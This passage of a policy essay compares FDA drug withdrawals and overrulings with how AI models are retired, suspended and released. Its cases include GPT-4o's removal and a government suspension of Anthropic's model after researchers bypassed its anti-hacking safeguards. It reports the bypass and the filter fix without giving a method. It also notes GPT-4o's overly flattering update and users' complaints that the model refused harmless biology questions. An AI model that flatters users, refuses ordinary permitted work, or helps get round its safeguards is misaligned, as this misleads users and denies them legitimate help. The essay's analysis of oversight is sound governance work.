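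No other drug was approved to reduce the risk, and several committee members were openly sorry to vote for withdrawal. One of them, Dr Ellenberg, answered the argument that patients needed the drug by saying, "Nobody needs a drug that doesn't work," but accepted that the trials had not proved Makena useless.

The FDA made its final decision in April 2023, two and a half years after the proposal (Craven, 2023, *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena*). By then, Covis had voluntarily withdrawn the drug (Contemporary OB/GYN, 2023, *FDA officially withdraws approval of Makena*), and its use had fallen by 45% since the trial's publication.

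Patients caused little of this delay directly. The manufacturer asked for a hearing nine days after the proposal. The FDA took ten months to grant it and another fourteen to prepare, partly because of disputes over documents. But demand had an indirect effect. The FDA's rules allowed a simpler procedure, and Herder believes the agency chose a fuller one, as it had with bevacizumab, so that the company and the patients who supported it could be heard.

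### Relyvrio and a promise to withdraw

Relyvrio was a treatment for ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling the muscles and usually kills within a few years. In a trial of 137 people, it appeared to slow their decline by about a quarter. The FDA's advisory committee first voted against the drug, then reconvened after pressure from outside groups and reversed its vote. The manufacturer, Amylyx, had told the committee that it would withdraw Relyvrio if a larger trial failed, though McCaffrey qualifies this promise with "sort of" in *Nearly Two Years After FDA Approval, Relyvrio Bombs Phase 3 for ALS*.

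In September 2022 the FDA gave the drug regular approval, not accelerated approval. The agency therefore had no special power to withdraw it quickly if the trial failed, and relied heavily on the company's promise to withdraw it.

On 8 March 2024 Amylyx announced that the trial had failed. Among 664 people, those on Relyvrio declined no more slowly than those on a placebo (p = 0.667), and the measures of muscle function and quality of life also showed no benefit. The company stopped promoting the drug at once. On 4 April it closed Relyvrio to new patients and began removing it from the market (Amylyx, 2024). People already taking the drug could continue free of charge if they and their doctors wished. Amylyx also cut about 70% of its staff.

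The formal withdrawal took much longer. FDA's *Amylyx Pharmaceuticals, Inc.; Withdrawal of Approval of New Drug Application for RELYVRIO* (2025) shows that marketing ended in October 2024 and the approval ended in August 2025, nearly eighteen months after the failed result. The delay hardly mattered to patients, because the company had stopped new prescriptions within four weeks of that result.

| | Bevacizumab | Makena | Relyvrio |
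|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Accelerated, 2008 | Accelerated, 2011 | Regular, 2022 |
| Follow-up result | Small delay in cancer growth, no longer survival | No effect on early births or babies' health | No effect on decline |
| Objectors | Genentech, many patients, most patient groups | Covis, some patients, medical and minority-health groups | No campaign that McCaffrey or Amylyx mentions |
| End | FDA revoked the breast cancer approval 11 months after proposing to | FDA revoked the approval 30 months after proposing to | Maker closed the drug to new patients after 27 days |

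Relyvrio was withdrawn quickly and Makena took longest, though their results were about equally clear. The main difference was that Amylyx did not contest the withdrawal. Its public promise would have made contesting it embarrassing, but the company was also influenced by the drug's prospects elsewhere. The failure meant the drug would lose its conditional approval in Canada, and European regulators had already rejected it. One company's good conduct is weak evidence that companies generally keep such promises. It does suggest that the manufacturer's attitude affects the speed of a withdrawal more than the strength of patients' feelings does, since people with ALS were as desperate as any group in these cases.

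### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on Thursday 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT without warning. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that some people complained that the change had disrupted their work. Others felt they had lost a companion, and one wrote that GPT-4o had helped with anxiety and depression. By Sunday Sam Altman had promised to bring the model back, and he called the sudden removal of models people depended on "a mistake".

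Withdrawing GPT-4o was a product decision. OpenAI wanted everyone to use GPT-5 and did not say that GPT-4o was too dangerous to keep, although that April it had withdrawn an update that made the same model too flattering. Restoring GPT-4o therefore did not overrule a safety finding. The episode shows that users can quickly get a company to reverse a choice about which product to offer, which is a much smaller concession than accepting a safety risk.

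OpenAI tried again six months later, announcing on 29 January 2026 that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. People again wrote of grief, and a petition to keep the model reached almost 21,000 signatures, according to TechRadar's *'I'm grieving': OpenAI has switched off ChatGPT-4o*, but this time the company went ahead with the withdrawal.

According to OpenAI (2026), people who wanted GPT-4o back had said that they liked its warmth and needed time to move creative work to another model. The company said it had since released GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, with a better personality and settings for warmth and enthusiasm. It reported that most people had moved to GPT-5.2 and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

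OpenAI did not say how many people that percentage represents, but ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025, and 0.1% of that would be 700,000 people, more than thirty times as many as signed the petition. The figure may also miss some people who preferred GPT-4o, because they had to select it while newer models were the default. It is still reasonable evidence that most users had found a substitute, whereas the petition could not have shown whether they had.

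OpenAI was facing lawsuits over GPT-4o by then, but it gave usage and better replacements as its reasons for retiring the model. The way it carried out the retirement fits that account, since a company recalling a model because it was dangerous would probably not have kept selling it to developers. Developers kept access through OpenAI's programming interface, and business customers could use GPT-4o in their customised chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

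### The suspension of Fable 5

The government's action against Anthropic's Fable 5 was a very fast safety recall. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, it received an order barring all foreign nationals, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic, from Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* calls this the first time a government's intervention led to the suspension of general access to a model.

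The administration gave national security as its reason. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of the safeguards meant to stop Fable 5 from helping with hacking, and officials feared that hostile users could do the same. Dario Amodei had resisted officials' requests to pull the model voluntarily, according to a Politico report cited in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

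Anthropic obeyed the order but disputed it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company said the government's letter gave no details of the concern. As the company understood it, the flaw was narrow and exposed only minor software weaknesses that other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that no leading developer could release a new model if the government applied the same standard to everyone. The company agreed that officials should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

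If Anthropic was right about the other models, the suspension prevented little harm, because an attacker could have used one of them instead. Anthropic's later tests supported this claim, but the company had the most to gain from that finding. Officials had to act before anyone knew whether the same method would unlock something worse, which could justify a short suspension. It is much harder to justify issuing an order without specifying the danger or what Anthropic had to do to end it.

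On 26 June the government let more than 100 selected American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported method in more than 99% of cases, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The filter also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, and an older model answered those instead.

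Outsiders can't easily tell how much safer this made Fable 5. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success and attempts were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Anthropic says the answers that slip through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. It also says the government's testing centre, then called CAISI, judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's evaluators thought well of the safeguards that had prompted the order, and nobody has publicly explained the discrepancy.

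The return also depended on a wider agreement. Anthropic promised to give the government early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, to report serious flaws quickly, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had approved Fable 5 to ensure "alignment across the US Government" and strengthen American leadership in AI. American leadership is a political aim that has no bearing on whether the safeguards work.

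### Whether users helped to bring Fable 5 back

Nothing in the published accounts suggests that users got the controls lifted. The accounts describe talks between Anthropic, the government and other companies, above all Amazon. Anthropic apologised to its customers and thanked them for their patience, but neither it nor the administration gave their complaints as a reason for lifting the controls. Anthropic also had a strong motive of its own, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove points out that investors would worry about a government that could switch off its models at will. The share sale depended on Anthropic having customers, so demand mattered indirectly, as it does in nearly every commercial decision.

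Users commented more on the safeguards than on the suspension. Many had complained before 12 June that Fable 5 refused too many harmless requests, and after its return some found that it refused even basic biology questions. Anthropic promised to distinguish misuse from legitimate work more accurately. A more precise filter would help everyone, but the company could also quiet the complaints by making the filter more lenient. User demand is more likely to weaken the safeguards through many small changes like that than through a campaign against a government order.

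Anthropic had planned to stop including Fable 5 in ordinary subscriptions after 7 July and charge for it by usage. After an online backlash, it extended subscribers' access until 12 July, according to Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026). The protest was about price, and Anthropic changed no safeguard in response.

### Setting the conditions before release

Before releasing a product, a developer or regulator should state precisely what result would lead to its withdrawal. For bevacizumab, the FDA required new trials to show either longer survival or a delay in cancer growth of "similar magnitude" to the one in E2100. Genentech could still argue that the trials had succeeded, because each found a statistically significant delay. A minimum delay of three months would have left less to argue about, since the delays were 0.9, 1.2 and 2.9 months. With a minimum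 of two months, one comparison would have passed and two would have failed, so the FDA would also have needed a rule for mixed results.

Makena shows that a precise condition is not enough. Everyone agreed that its trial had failed, but withdrawal was not automatic, so Covis could keep selling the drug during the dispute. A failed result should therefore automatically stop new users from starting. Amylyx did this voluntarily. Existing patients can usually continue until the final decision, because they bear most of the risk. Stopping new users also gives the company less reason to prolong a hearing, because its sales are already shrinking.

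Users should know from the start that a provisionally approved product may be withdrawn. Vitry and colleagues suggest that patients sign a statement that a drug is only conditionally available, and that its label carry a visible mark until the evidence is complete. Many patients would still object to losing the drug, but they would have known that its approval was provisional.

For AI models, the condition for withdrawal will more often be a newly discovered flaw than a failed trial. After the suspension, Anthropic and several partners began drafting a scale for rating methods of bypassing a model's safeguards. It would score how much an attacker gains beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack the method allows, how easily it can be turned into a real attack and how easily others could find it. With an agreed scale and a published threshold, Anthropic and the government could have argued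 in June about a score instead of the word "narrow". But the companies should not set the threshold alone, because it determines when they must stop selling a model.

### Replacement and transition

People give up a product more easily when they have something else to use. OpenAI's second attempt to withdraw a model went better than its first partly because the newer models had some of the qualities people missed. Sometimes there is no replacement, as with Makena, and a regulator can only be honest about that. Witten agreed with the FDA's drug centre that keeping an ineffective drug on sale could discourage companies from developing a better one.

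A transition can also meet the strongest part of users' demand without cancelling the withdrawal. During the dispute over bevacizumab (Avastin), the breast cancer charity Susan G. Komen for the Cure asked that women who were doing well on the drug be able to stay on it, with insurers paying. This was a narrower request than keeping the approval for every future patient, and it resembles what Amylyx later offered people with ALS. Pink Sheet's *How to Withdraw a Drug* notes that Genentech and the FDA had time to prepare in the eleven months between the proposal and the decision.

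How much notice users should get depends on who would be harmed in the meantime. Platformer recommends at least several months' notice before a company shuts off an AI model, except where there is a risk of catastrophic harm. OpenAI gave two weeks' notice in 2026, which was short for a retirement it did not consider an emergency, even though people had known since August that it wanted to retire the model. If a model has a flaw that lets users attack other people's computers, attackers can keep exploiting it during the notice period. The developer should therefore take the model offline immediately and offer an older one in its place, as Anthropic could because the order did not cover its other models.

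### Separating the hearing from the decision

In both FDA hearings, the drug centre's reviewers and the company were opposing parties, with the reviewers arguing for withdrawal. An official who had not taken part in the review presided. Witten presided over the Makena hearing and wrote a recommendation, and the commissioner and chief scientist then decided. Janet Woodcock, the acting commissioner when the hearing was granted, had stepped aside because of her earlier involvement with the drug. Hamburg said she had spoken to both her own reviewers and Genentech about bevacizumab only on the formal record, and did not know how she would decide until she had studied that record.

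This arrangement lets patients speak to someone who has not yet made up their mind, without letting them or the company contact that person privately. It also takes a lot of time. One official described the bevacizumab proceedings to Herder as "Armageddon", and afterwards the FDA preferred to give companies several chances to withdraw a drug voluntarily. The hearing should therefore have a deadline. For an AI model that may harm third parties, the hearing should follow a temporary suspension, perhaps within two weeks, and the suspension should lapse unless officials publish a reason to extend it.

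The organiser of the hearing should ask users about things only they know, such as how a side effect feels, what they would lose if the product were withdrawn and how much risk they would accept. Patients can't tell from their own case whether a drug prolonged their life. The organiser should also look for people who were harmed by the product or stopped using it, because few of them will come unasked.

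A developer can copy the arrangement on a small scale. The team that earns money from a model argues for keeping it, the safety team argues for withdrawing it, and someone whose pay doesn't depend on the outcome decides and publishes the reasons.

### Signs that a withdrawal is being bargained away

Some negotiation is legitimate. The new filter for Fable 5 addressed the flaw that led to the order, and OpenAI was free to restore a model it had removed for convenience. Officials should be more suspicious when a company offers something that does not reduce the original danger in exchange for keeping its product on sale. Part of Anthropic's agreement is hard to classify by that test. Early access for government testers may well make later models safer, but computing power for joint research did nothing to repair Fable 5.

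Another warning sign is that the company got a bad main result before it identified the group of users who supposedly benefit. With gefitinib, a tumour mutation identified the patients likely to respond, whereas Covis had a group of 87 women and a favourable analysis. Officials can ask for new evidence before restoring the product, as they did with gefitinib.

A company's offer to run another study deserves the same caution. The study should measure the harm or benefit in dispute, and the company should explain why it cannot run the study with the product off the market, since most new drugs are tested before they are sold. If sales continue during the study, the company should agree to a date when they will stop, even if the study is unfinished.

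Companies may also warn that withdrawal will drive people to something worse. Covis predicted that pharmacies would mix their own versions of Makena under weaker quality controls. The danger was real, but Witten answered that keeping an ineffective drug approved was the wrong way to deal with it. An AI developer can similarly argue that users would move to a rival with weaker safeguards. Officials should ask whether they could act directly against the worse product, and how many people would switch to it.

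## Deciding who may overrule the reviewers or change the rule

Senior FDA officials can approve a drug against their reviewers' advice, or reject one the reviewers would have approved. Similarly, testers at AI companies report what they find, and executives decide whether to release the model. Those executives can usually also propose changes to the policy on when to delay a release. In several well-documented cases, a superior overruled reviewers who had kept to their standard.

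### The eteplirsen decision

Eteplirsen, Sarepta's first drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, was meant to raise dystrophin levels, like the two drugs that the ESSENCE trial tested. It reached the market three years before the first of those two. In the main study, eight boys took eteplirsen and four took a placebo for 24 weeks, then all 12 took the drug. Sarepta then compared their walking distances with records of untreated boys from elsewhere. The FDA's reviewers objected that walking distance depends partly on effort, and that a boy who knows he is taking a promising drug may try harder.

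The FDA eventually relied on dystrophin instead. In muscle samples from 12 patients in another study, average dystrophin rose from 0.16% of the level in healthy muscle to 0.44% after 48 weeks. Nobody knew how much a boy would need to keep walking for longer.

Families filled the advisory committee's meeting in April 2016. About fifty people spoke, nearly all for approval. The committee voted seven to six that the dystrophin result was not reasonably likely to predict a benefit. It also voted seven to three, with three abstentions, that the walking results did not show a benefit.

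Janet Woodcock, who then ran the FDA's drug centre, decided to approve eteplirsen anyway. She argued that the rise in dystrophin was real, that even small amounts might help, and that the FDA should be flexible about a fatal disease with few treatments. Ellis Unger, whose office had reviewed the drug, appealed to the commissioner, Robert Califf. Luciana Borio, the acting chief scientist, examined the dispute and agreed with Unger. Her report also recorded Woodcock's concern that Sarepta needed capital to keep developing such drugs. Califf deferred to Woodcock, and the FDA granted accelerated approval that September.

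The reviewers heard the same testimony as Woodcock, and it did not change their advice. If the families influenced the outcome, it was through an official with the power to weigh the evidence differently. Woodcock may have been right about the drug, but Sarepta's finances had no bearing on whether the drug worked. Outsiders can make that criticism only because the FDA published the memos from both sides.

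### Elevidys, from approval to restriction

Elevidys, also from Sarepta, is a gene therapy that makes muscles produce a shortened form of dystrophin. The FDA's biologics centre reviewed it. In May 2023 an advisory committee voted eight to six for accelerated approval, but the centre's reviewers advised against it. Peter Marks, the centre's director, overruled them in June and approved Elevidys for four- and five-year-olds who could walk. An earlier trial had missed its main goal, but its results looked favourable in that age group.

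The results of the next trial came out four months later. Among 125 boys aged four to seven, those on Elevidys scored 0.65 points better on a 34-point movement scale after a year than those on placebo. The difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.24), but boys on the drug did better on some secondary measures, such as how fast they could stand up from the floor.

Marks relied on those secondary measures in June 2024, when he expanded the approval to nearly all patients aged four and over. He granted regular approval for boys who could walk and accelerated approval for boys who could not, although the trial had included only the first group. He again overrode his reviewers, and this time he also overrode senior officials in his centre. They objected that when a trial misses its main goal, favourable secondary results justify another study but do not prove that the drug works.

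In the first half of 2025, two teenage boys who could not walk died of liver failure after treatment with Elevidys. A man in a trial of another Sarepta gene therapy, which used the same type of virus, also died. By then Vinay Prasad, whom BioPharma Dive describes as a staunch critic of Marks, had replaced him. On 18 July the FDA asked Sarepta to stop all shipments of Elevidys. The company refused at first but agreed three days later. Families protested, and on 28 July the FDA said that treatment could resume for boys able to walk. It had concluded that the recent death of an eight-year-old in Brazil was unrelated to the therapy.

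Prasad left the agency the next day but returned within weeks. The right-wing influencer Laura Loomer had targeted Prasad, partly over his action against the company, according to *F.D.A. Commissioner Marty Makary Resigns After Weeks of Pressure* (Jewett, 2026). Senator Ron Johnson also reportedly pressed the FDA about the restrictions, so families had powerful allies.

In November 2025, after patients had died, the FDA removed boys who cannot walk from the drug's label and added its most serious type of warning, about liver injury and liver failure. The approved group is now close to the one the trial studied, so the reviewers' 2024 position largely prevailed for the patients at greatest risk.

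### What the AMT-130 data could show

AMT-130 is an experimental gene therapy for Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disorder that is fatal within 15 to 20 years of the first symptoms. No approved treatment slows it. Surgeons infuse a harmless virus deep into the brain in an operation lasting eight to ten hours. The virus delivers genetic instructions to make less of the protein that causes the damage.

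The manufacturer, uniQure (2026), randomly assigned 26 Americans to a low dose, a high dose or a sham operation without the drug. HDBuzz's *The road ahead for uniQure* (2026) explains that after a year the treated patients were not clearly doing better than the ten who had the sham. This result didn't rule out a benefit, because the groups were small, the study was mainly about safety, and Huntington's progresses slowly.

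To assess longer-term results, uniQure used an external control, a comparison group from outside the trial. The group came from Enroll-HD, which follows people with Huntington's without giving them an experimental treatment. Statisticians matched the two groups by propensity score, the estimated chance that someone with given recorded characteristics would be in the treated group. People with similar scores tend to resemble each other in those characteristics but can still differ in ways nobody recorded.

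The three-year results came out in September 2025. Twelve people on the high dose had lost 0.38 points on a combined rating scale, and their matched counterparts had lost 1.52, according to AgencyIQ's *UniQure controversy, Prasad exit leave rare disease field wondering where FDA stands* (2026). The company calculated the slowing as:

1 − (0.38 / 1.52) = 75%

The low dose showed no similar effect.

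The estimated benefit depends on the assumption that patients would have lost 1.52 points without treatment. If people who volunteer for brain surgery have better support at home and would have lost only 0.9 points, the true slowing is about 58%. If they would have lost 0.38 points, the same as with treatment, the therapy had no effect.

### The argument over the comparison

UniQure says that the FDA accepted this approach in November 2024. According to Fierce Biotech's *UniQure shares crash 40% as FDA rejects early approval path*, uniQure's chief executive, Matt Kapusta, said the agency had stated in writing that the data, compared with an external control, could be the primary basis for an application. On 3 November 2025 the company disclosed that the FDA no longer agreed.

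A senior FDA official, speaking anonymously to reporters the following March, denied that the agency had made any such promise. He disputed "that those people are a fair comparator", but not the arithmetic. According to BioSpace's *FDA Official Fires Back at UniQure, Doubles Down on Sham-Controlled Trial*, he added that the agency had wanted a comparison group inside the trial from the beginning. Both sides could be telling the truth, since the FDA may have agreed that the company could submit such data without agreeing that this particular comparison would be good enough. Publishing the 2024 document would probably settle what the agency said.

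In March 2026 uniQure announced that the FDA had strongly recommended a new trial, in which some patients would have a sham operation and neither patients nor their doctors would know who had received the drug. Walid Abi-Saab, the company's chief medical officer, said patients given the sham operation would spend up to 12 hours under anaesthetic and have a shallow hole drilled in the skull. He said in Fierce Biotech's *Pressure builds as back-and-forth between uniQure and FDA intensifies* that after two or three years they might be too ill to benefit from the therapy. The anonymous official replied that surgeons would not need to drill, only to anaesthetise patients and make "one to three nicks in the scalp". A spokesman for the health department pointed out that uniQure had already run a trial with sham surgery.

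Whatever one thinks of the sham operation, the FDA had good reason to doubt the comparison. Later results strengthened that doubt, because their statistical significance depended on which untreated people the company compared its patients with. In September 2026, uniQure (2026) reported that the high dose had slowed the disease in twelve patients by 44% after four years, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.144). That analysis used an updated external control. With the earlier control, the slowing was 54% and the p-value was 0.041, just inside the usual limit of 0.05.

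uniQure argues that the updated control group was misleading because much of its data was missing and the people still in it after four years were unusually healthy. That is plausible. The therapy also looked better on a measure of how well people manage everyday life, with 61% slowing, and an updated three-year analysis of all 15 high-dose patients showed 80% on the combined scale. The evidence does not show that AMT-130 fails. But it leaves the size of any benefit very uncertain, and a randomised comparison would answer the question much better.

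### Why the FDA reversed itself on AMT-130

Patients had begun to organise soon after the first objection. One petition, *Bring Hope to Huntington's Disease Families*, urged the FDA to "honor its prior guidance and expedite review". Together with a second petition, it gathered more than 48,000 signatures, which five organisations delivered by hand on 22 January 2026. HDBuzz's *Huntington’s Disease Community Advocacy Helps Land Critical FDA Meeting for AMT-130* (2026) credits the campaign with helping uniQure get an urgent meeting with the agency. However, its writer works for one of the five organisations, and the FDA usually grants such meetings within 30 days of a request.

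The meeting did not change the officials' minds, and they went on to recommend the sham trial. On 5 March the anonymous official called AMT-130 a failed product, according to Bloomberg's *UniQure Huntington Drug a Failed Product, FDA Official Says* (2026). The next day news broke that Prasad, whose centre was responsible for AMT-130, would leave again. He left at the end of April, and Marty Makary, the FDA commissioner, resigned on 12 May. On 17 June uniQure announced that the FDA would now accept the three-year data as the basis for an application. The four-year results did not appear until September, so nothing published in the meantime explains the change.

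Being Patient's *Huntington's Gene Therapy Back on Track to File for FDA Approval* presents the reversal as following a backlash from patient groups and scientific experts. But the FDA also became more accommodating to several other companies in the same weeks. BioSpace's *UniQure plans Q3 submission for Huntington's gene therapy after FDA reverses course* mentions a flu vaccine and treatments for a rare blood disease and Friedreich's ataxia. Barrie (2026), in *UniQure to seek approval of Huntington's gene therapy after FDA U-turn*, adds a melanoma treatment. A change of leadership can explain those other decisions, which a Huntington's petition cannot.

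The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump FDA chief is leaving after angering pharma CEOs, vaping lobbyists* (2026) reports that Prasad twice lost his job because of conflicts with specialty drug companies and rare-disease groups. Makary had more enemies, including the vaping industry and opponents of abortion. Four people told Jewett that he finally left because he opposed the administration's decision to authorise fruit-flavoured e-cigarettes. Jewett also reports that frustrated biotech executives and investors had complained to the White House.

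Investors had a lot at stake. uniQure's shares fell by about 40% when the FDA's request for a new trial became public in March and rose by 62% when the market opened on the day of the reversal. Patients, companies and investors all wanted the same outcome, but the companies and investors probably had better access than patients to the people who could replace the officials.

The FDA's inconsistency made all of them more persuasive. More than half a dozen drug companies said the agency had rejected their drugs or demanded new studies after its staff had encouraged them to proceed. At a Senate hearing in February, Kirsten Gillibrand criticised late changes in the agency's position on trial design. If uniQure's account of 2024 is accurate, the petitioners were asking the FDA to keep its word, which is easier to defend than asking it to lower its standard. The FDA should still be able to correct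 a mistake in its advice, provided it explains what it got wrong.

The change of leadership was probably the immediate cause of the reversal. Patient pressure was one of several reasons for that change, but it is hard to show that this was the main one. HDBuzz's *The Other Shoe Drops* (2026), which strongly supports the patients' campaign, also says the FDA's motives are unclear.

It is also unclear whether anyone overruled the reviewers in June. Makary had said the agency's decisions reflected its reviewers' views, but AgencyIQ notes that Prasad appeared to overrule subordinates in several cases. The new leaders may have overridden sceptical reviewers, or let reviewers return to a position that Prasad had overridden.

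The FDA accepted the application for review in November and aims to decide by 1 May 2027, according to HDBuzz's *FDA sets May 2027 decision date on AMT-130 gene therapy for HD*. It tentatively plans to consult an advisory committee. The confirmatory study will give AMT-130 to about two-thirds of roughly 200 people and ordinary care to the rest, and follow them for three years. uniQure expects to begin screening volunteers before the end of 2026, so the study may be under way before any approval. Both groups will be followed over the same period in the same study, which is an improvement on the comparison with Enroll-HD. But without sham surgery, patients will know whether they had the therapy, and that may influence how well they say they are coping.

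### The rare disease framework

On 14 October 2026 the FDA announced a Rare Disease Framework Initiative, which is meant to tailor the evidence the agency requires to each disease, product and patient group. Kyle Diamantas, then acting commissioner, wrote in FDA's *Delivering Answers and Hope for Rare Disease Families* (2026) that 75 members of the rare-disease community gave feedback at a public meeting. He wants reviewers to hear about patients' experiences earlier and to consult outside experts on particular diseases. He also promises to maintain the highest standards of safety and effectiveness.

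Hearing from patients early could improve a trial, because they know which abilities they most want to keep and which study visits are too exhausting. Listening then is better than waiting until a company has finished a trial that the FDA doesn't trust. Investors may also benefit. One analyst in *FDA 'reset' continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs* (Jensen, 2026) thought they would face less of a "guessing game".

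A flexible framework can still leave important choices to whoever is in charge. The FDA also promised flexibility under Makary, and it published a new pathway for individualised treatments a week before uniQure disclosed the request for a sham-controlled trial. Most of his programmes never went through formal rulemaking, so a successor could easily drop them. Unless the FDA states when it will accept an external control, that decision will also depend on who is in charge under the framework.

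The FDA's leadership has already changed again. *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* (Bascom and Cooper, 2026) reports that Diamantas's resignation took effect on 4 December. His replacement, Sara Brenner, has been an adviser to the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. The White House had withdrawn its nominee for permanent commissioner in November, and *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner* (Gardner, 2026) reports that some analysts expect no permanent one for the rest of President Trump's term. The drug and biologics centres have had permanent directors since September, which may bring some stability.

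### Who can release a model over testers' doubts

AI testers have less formal standing than FDA reviewers. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results of tests for dangerous abilities and advises on whether the safeguards are sufficient. Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, the company's leaders make the final decision and can reject the group's advice, although the board can reverse them. Under Anthropic's policy of the same period, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" made the decision.

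It makes sense for someone to have the power to overrule reviewers, since testers can be wrong and a company has to decide eventually. OpenAI's leaders have used this power both to launch the flattering GPT-4o update in 2025, despite some testers' unease, and to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026. But unlike FDA officials, an AI company's executives have a direct interest in the launch.

These executives can also change the standard. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The company reasons that holding back protects people less once the same danger is available elsewhere. It promised to confirm first that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, check that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall danger, and stay more protective than the other developer.

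Those are sensible conditions, but OpenAI judges whether it has met them. The last condition is also weak, because if a rival has no safeguards, almost any safeguard is more protective. A second dangerous model can add to the harm from the first, for example by reaching more people or being easier to use.

Anthropic went further in February 2026. Its original 2023 policy had committed it to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The new version replaced the commitment to pause alone with published safety goals and regular reports on risk. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that stopping would not help anyone if competitors pressed ahead. If only the most careful developer pauses, the others set the pace of development, and the careful one may lose its influence over safety research and law.

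The argument is reasonable, but acting on it removes the promise when it was most needed, since a company hardly needs a rule to make it pause when pausing has no drawbacks. Anthropic's delays in November 2026 show that it can still hold models back without the rule, but customers and officials now have to rely on its leaders continuing to think such delays worthwhile. Both companies justified their changes by what competitors might do, not by what users were asking for.

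The timing of a rule change can matter as much as its content. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its next level of models, so that it no longer covered theft by the most sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard. Anthropic said it would still protect against most insiders, and perfect security against a foreign state's agents may have been unrealistic. But outsiders could not tell whether the company changed the rule because it had found a better one or because it expected to break the old one.

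### Whom the government's testers answer to

Government testers could offer a second opinion, but only if their superiors allowed it. According to PBS News, CAISSI's staff were reporting informally to the White House in 2026. Agency staff normally keep the White House informed, and officials need to hear quickly about a model that could help attackers, but an informal arrangement leaves no record of who asked for a finding to be changed. CAISSI also had no permanent leader, so nobody was clearly responsible for refusing such requests.

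Political officials can also overrule testers by being stricter than they are, as happened with Fable 5 if Anthropic's account of the centre's findings is right. If officials had other information, they could have said so without revealing the details. An FDA commissioner who overrules the drug centre at least has a reviewer's written recommendation to respond to. The public has never seen an equivalent document for an AI model.

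### Making an overruling visible

The FDA cases differ greatly in what outsiders can learn from them.

| Decision | Reviewers' advice | Who decided | Explanation available to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eteplirsen, 2016 | Reject | Woodcock, with Califf's support | Memos from both sides |
| Elevidys, 2023 and 2024 | Reject, then do not expand as proposed | Marks | His memos and the staff's reviews |
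| AMT-130, June 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Mainly uniQure's announcement |

The simplest improvement is to require anyone who overrules a reviewer or tester to give written reasons. The document should name the person, state what the reviewers recommended, say which evidence outweighed it, and include any commercial or political reasons that played a part. For an AI release, it should appear no later than the model. A chief executive who believes a delay would let a less careful rival take the lead can write that down, and others can then judge whether it happened. The same duty should apply to an official who blocks a product the reviewers would have allowed.

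Reviewers should also be able to publish their own account, because the person who overruled them may soften their objections or leave some out. Developers can remove details that would help attackers, and testers can sign as a team if they fear for their careers. California's SB 53 already forbids large developers from punishing staff who report certain serious dangers and requires an anonymous internal channel for such reports, but it does not require developers to publish a tester's dissent.

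Companies have been slow even to explain how staff can object. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, has outside experts grade developers in its AI Safety Index. The July 2025 edition found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy, and that it did so after press reports about restrictive agreements with departing staff.

Reviewers may be less frank if they expect the public to read their notes, and some may use publicity to block a decision they dislike. But disputes tend to become public anyway, in a worse form. In March 2026 an anonymous official attacked AMT-130 to reporters, while the company chose which parts of the FDA's advice to disclose.

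Changes to a rule need a different safeguard, because executives who rewrite the rule do not have to overrule anyone. A developer could promise that if it relaxes a rule, any model it releases within the next 60 days will still have to meet the old one. Under that promise, Anthropic could not have applied its change of 14 May 2025 to Claude Opus 4, which it released on 22 May. Stricter rules could take effect at once. SB 53 offers less protection. It gives a large developer 30 days after changing its framework to publish the new version and its reasons, and the model may already be on sale by then.

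When the old rule is mistaken, the developer should announce an exception for that one model and defend it, leaving the general rule in place until the 60 days are up. OpenAI would find this hardest after a rival's release, when it could lose many customers in two months. A waiting period also cannot stop a company that plans ahead. In February 2026, Anthropic could still have dropped its commitment to pause, but the old commitment would have covered any model it released before late April.

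The FDA could adopt a version of this for drugs. When it withdraws written advice that a company has relied on, it should publish the scientific reason, with the company's consent where the law requires it. When new leaders relax a standard for an application that their predecessors resisted, they should publish the reviewers' current view alongside their own. The FDA still has time to do this for AMT-130 before the decision in May 2027.

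## Adding checks the first decision-maker cannot waive

An official who has to publish reasons for overruling the reviewers can still overrule them. A second body can limit the harm from a mistaken approval if it has a power that the official cannot take away. Medicare used such a power against aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that the FDA had approved.

### The approval of aducanumab

Biogen designed aducanumab, sold as Aduhelm, to remove amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. In March 2019 the company stopped its two main trials because an early analysis suggested that both would fail. Seven months later, with more data, it said that one had succeeded. Patients on the high dose in that trial had declined 22% more slowly than those on placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. The other trial, which had the same design, found no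 benefit. About 40% of patients on the high dose developed swelling or bleeding in the brain, usually without symptoms.

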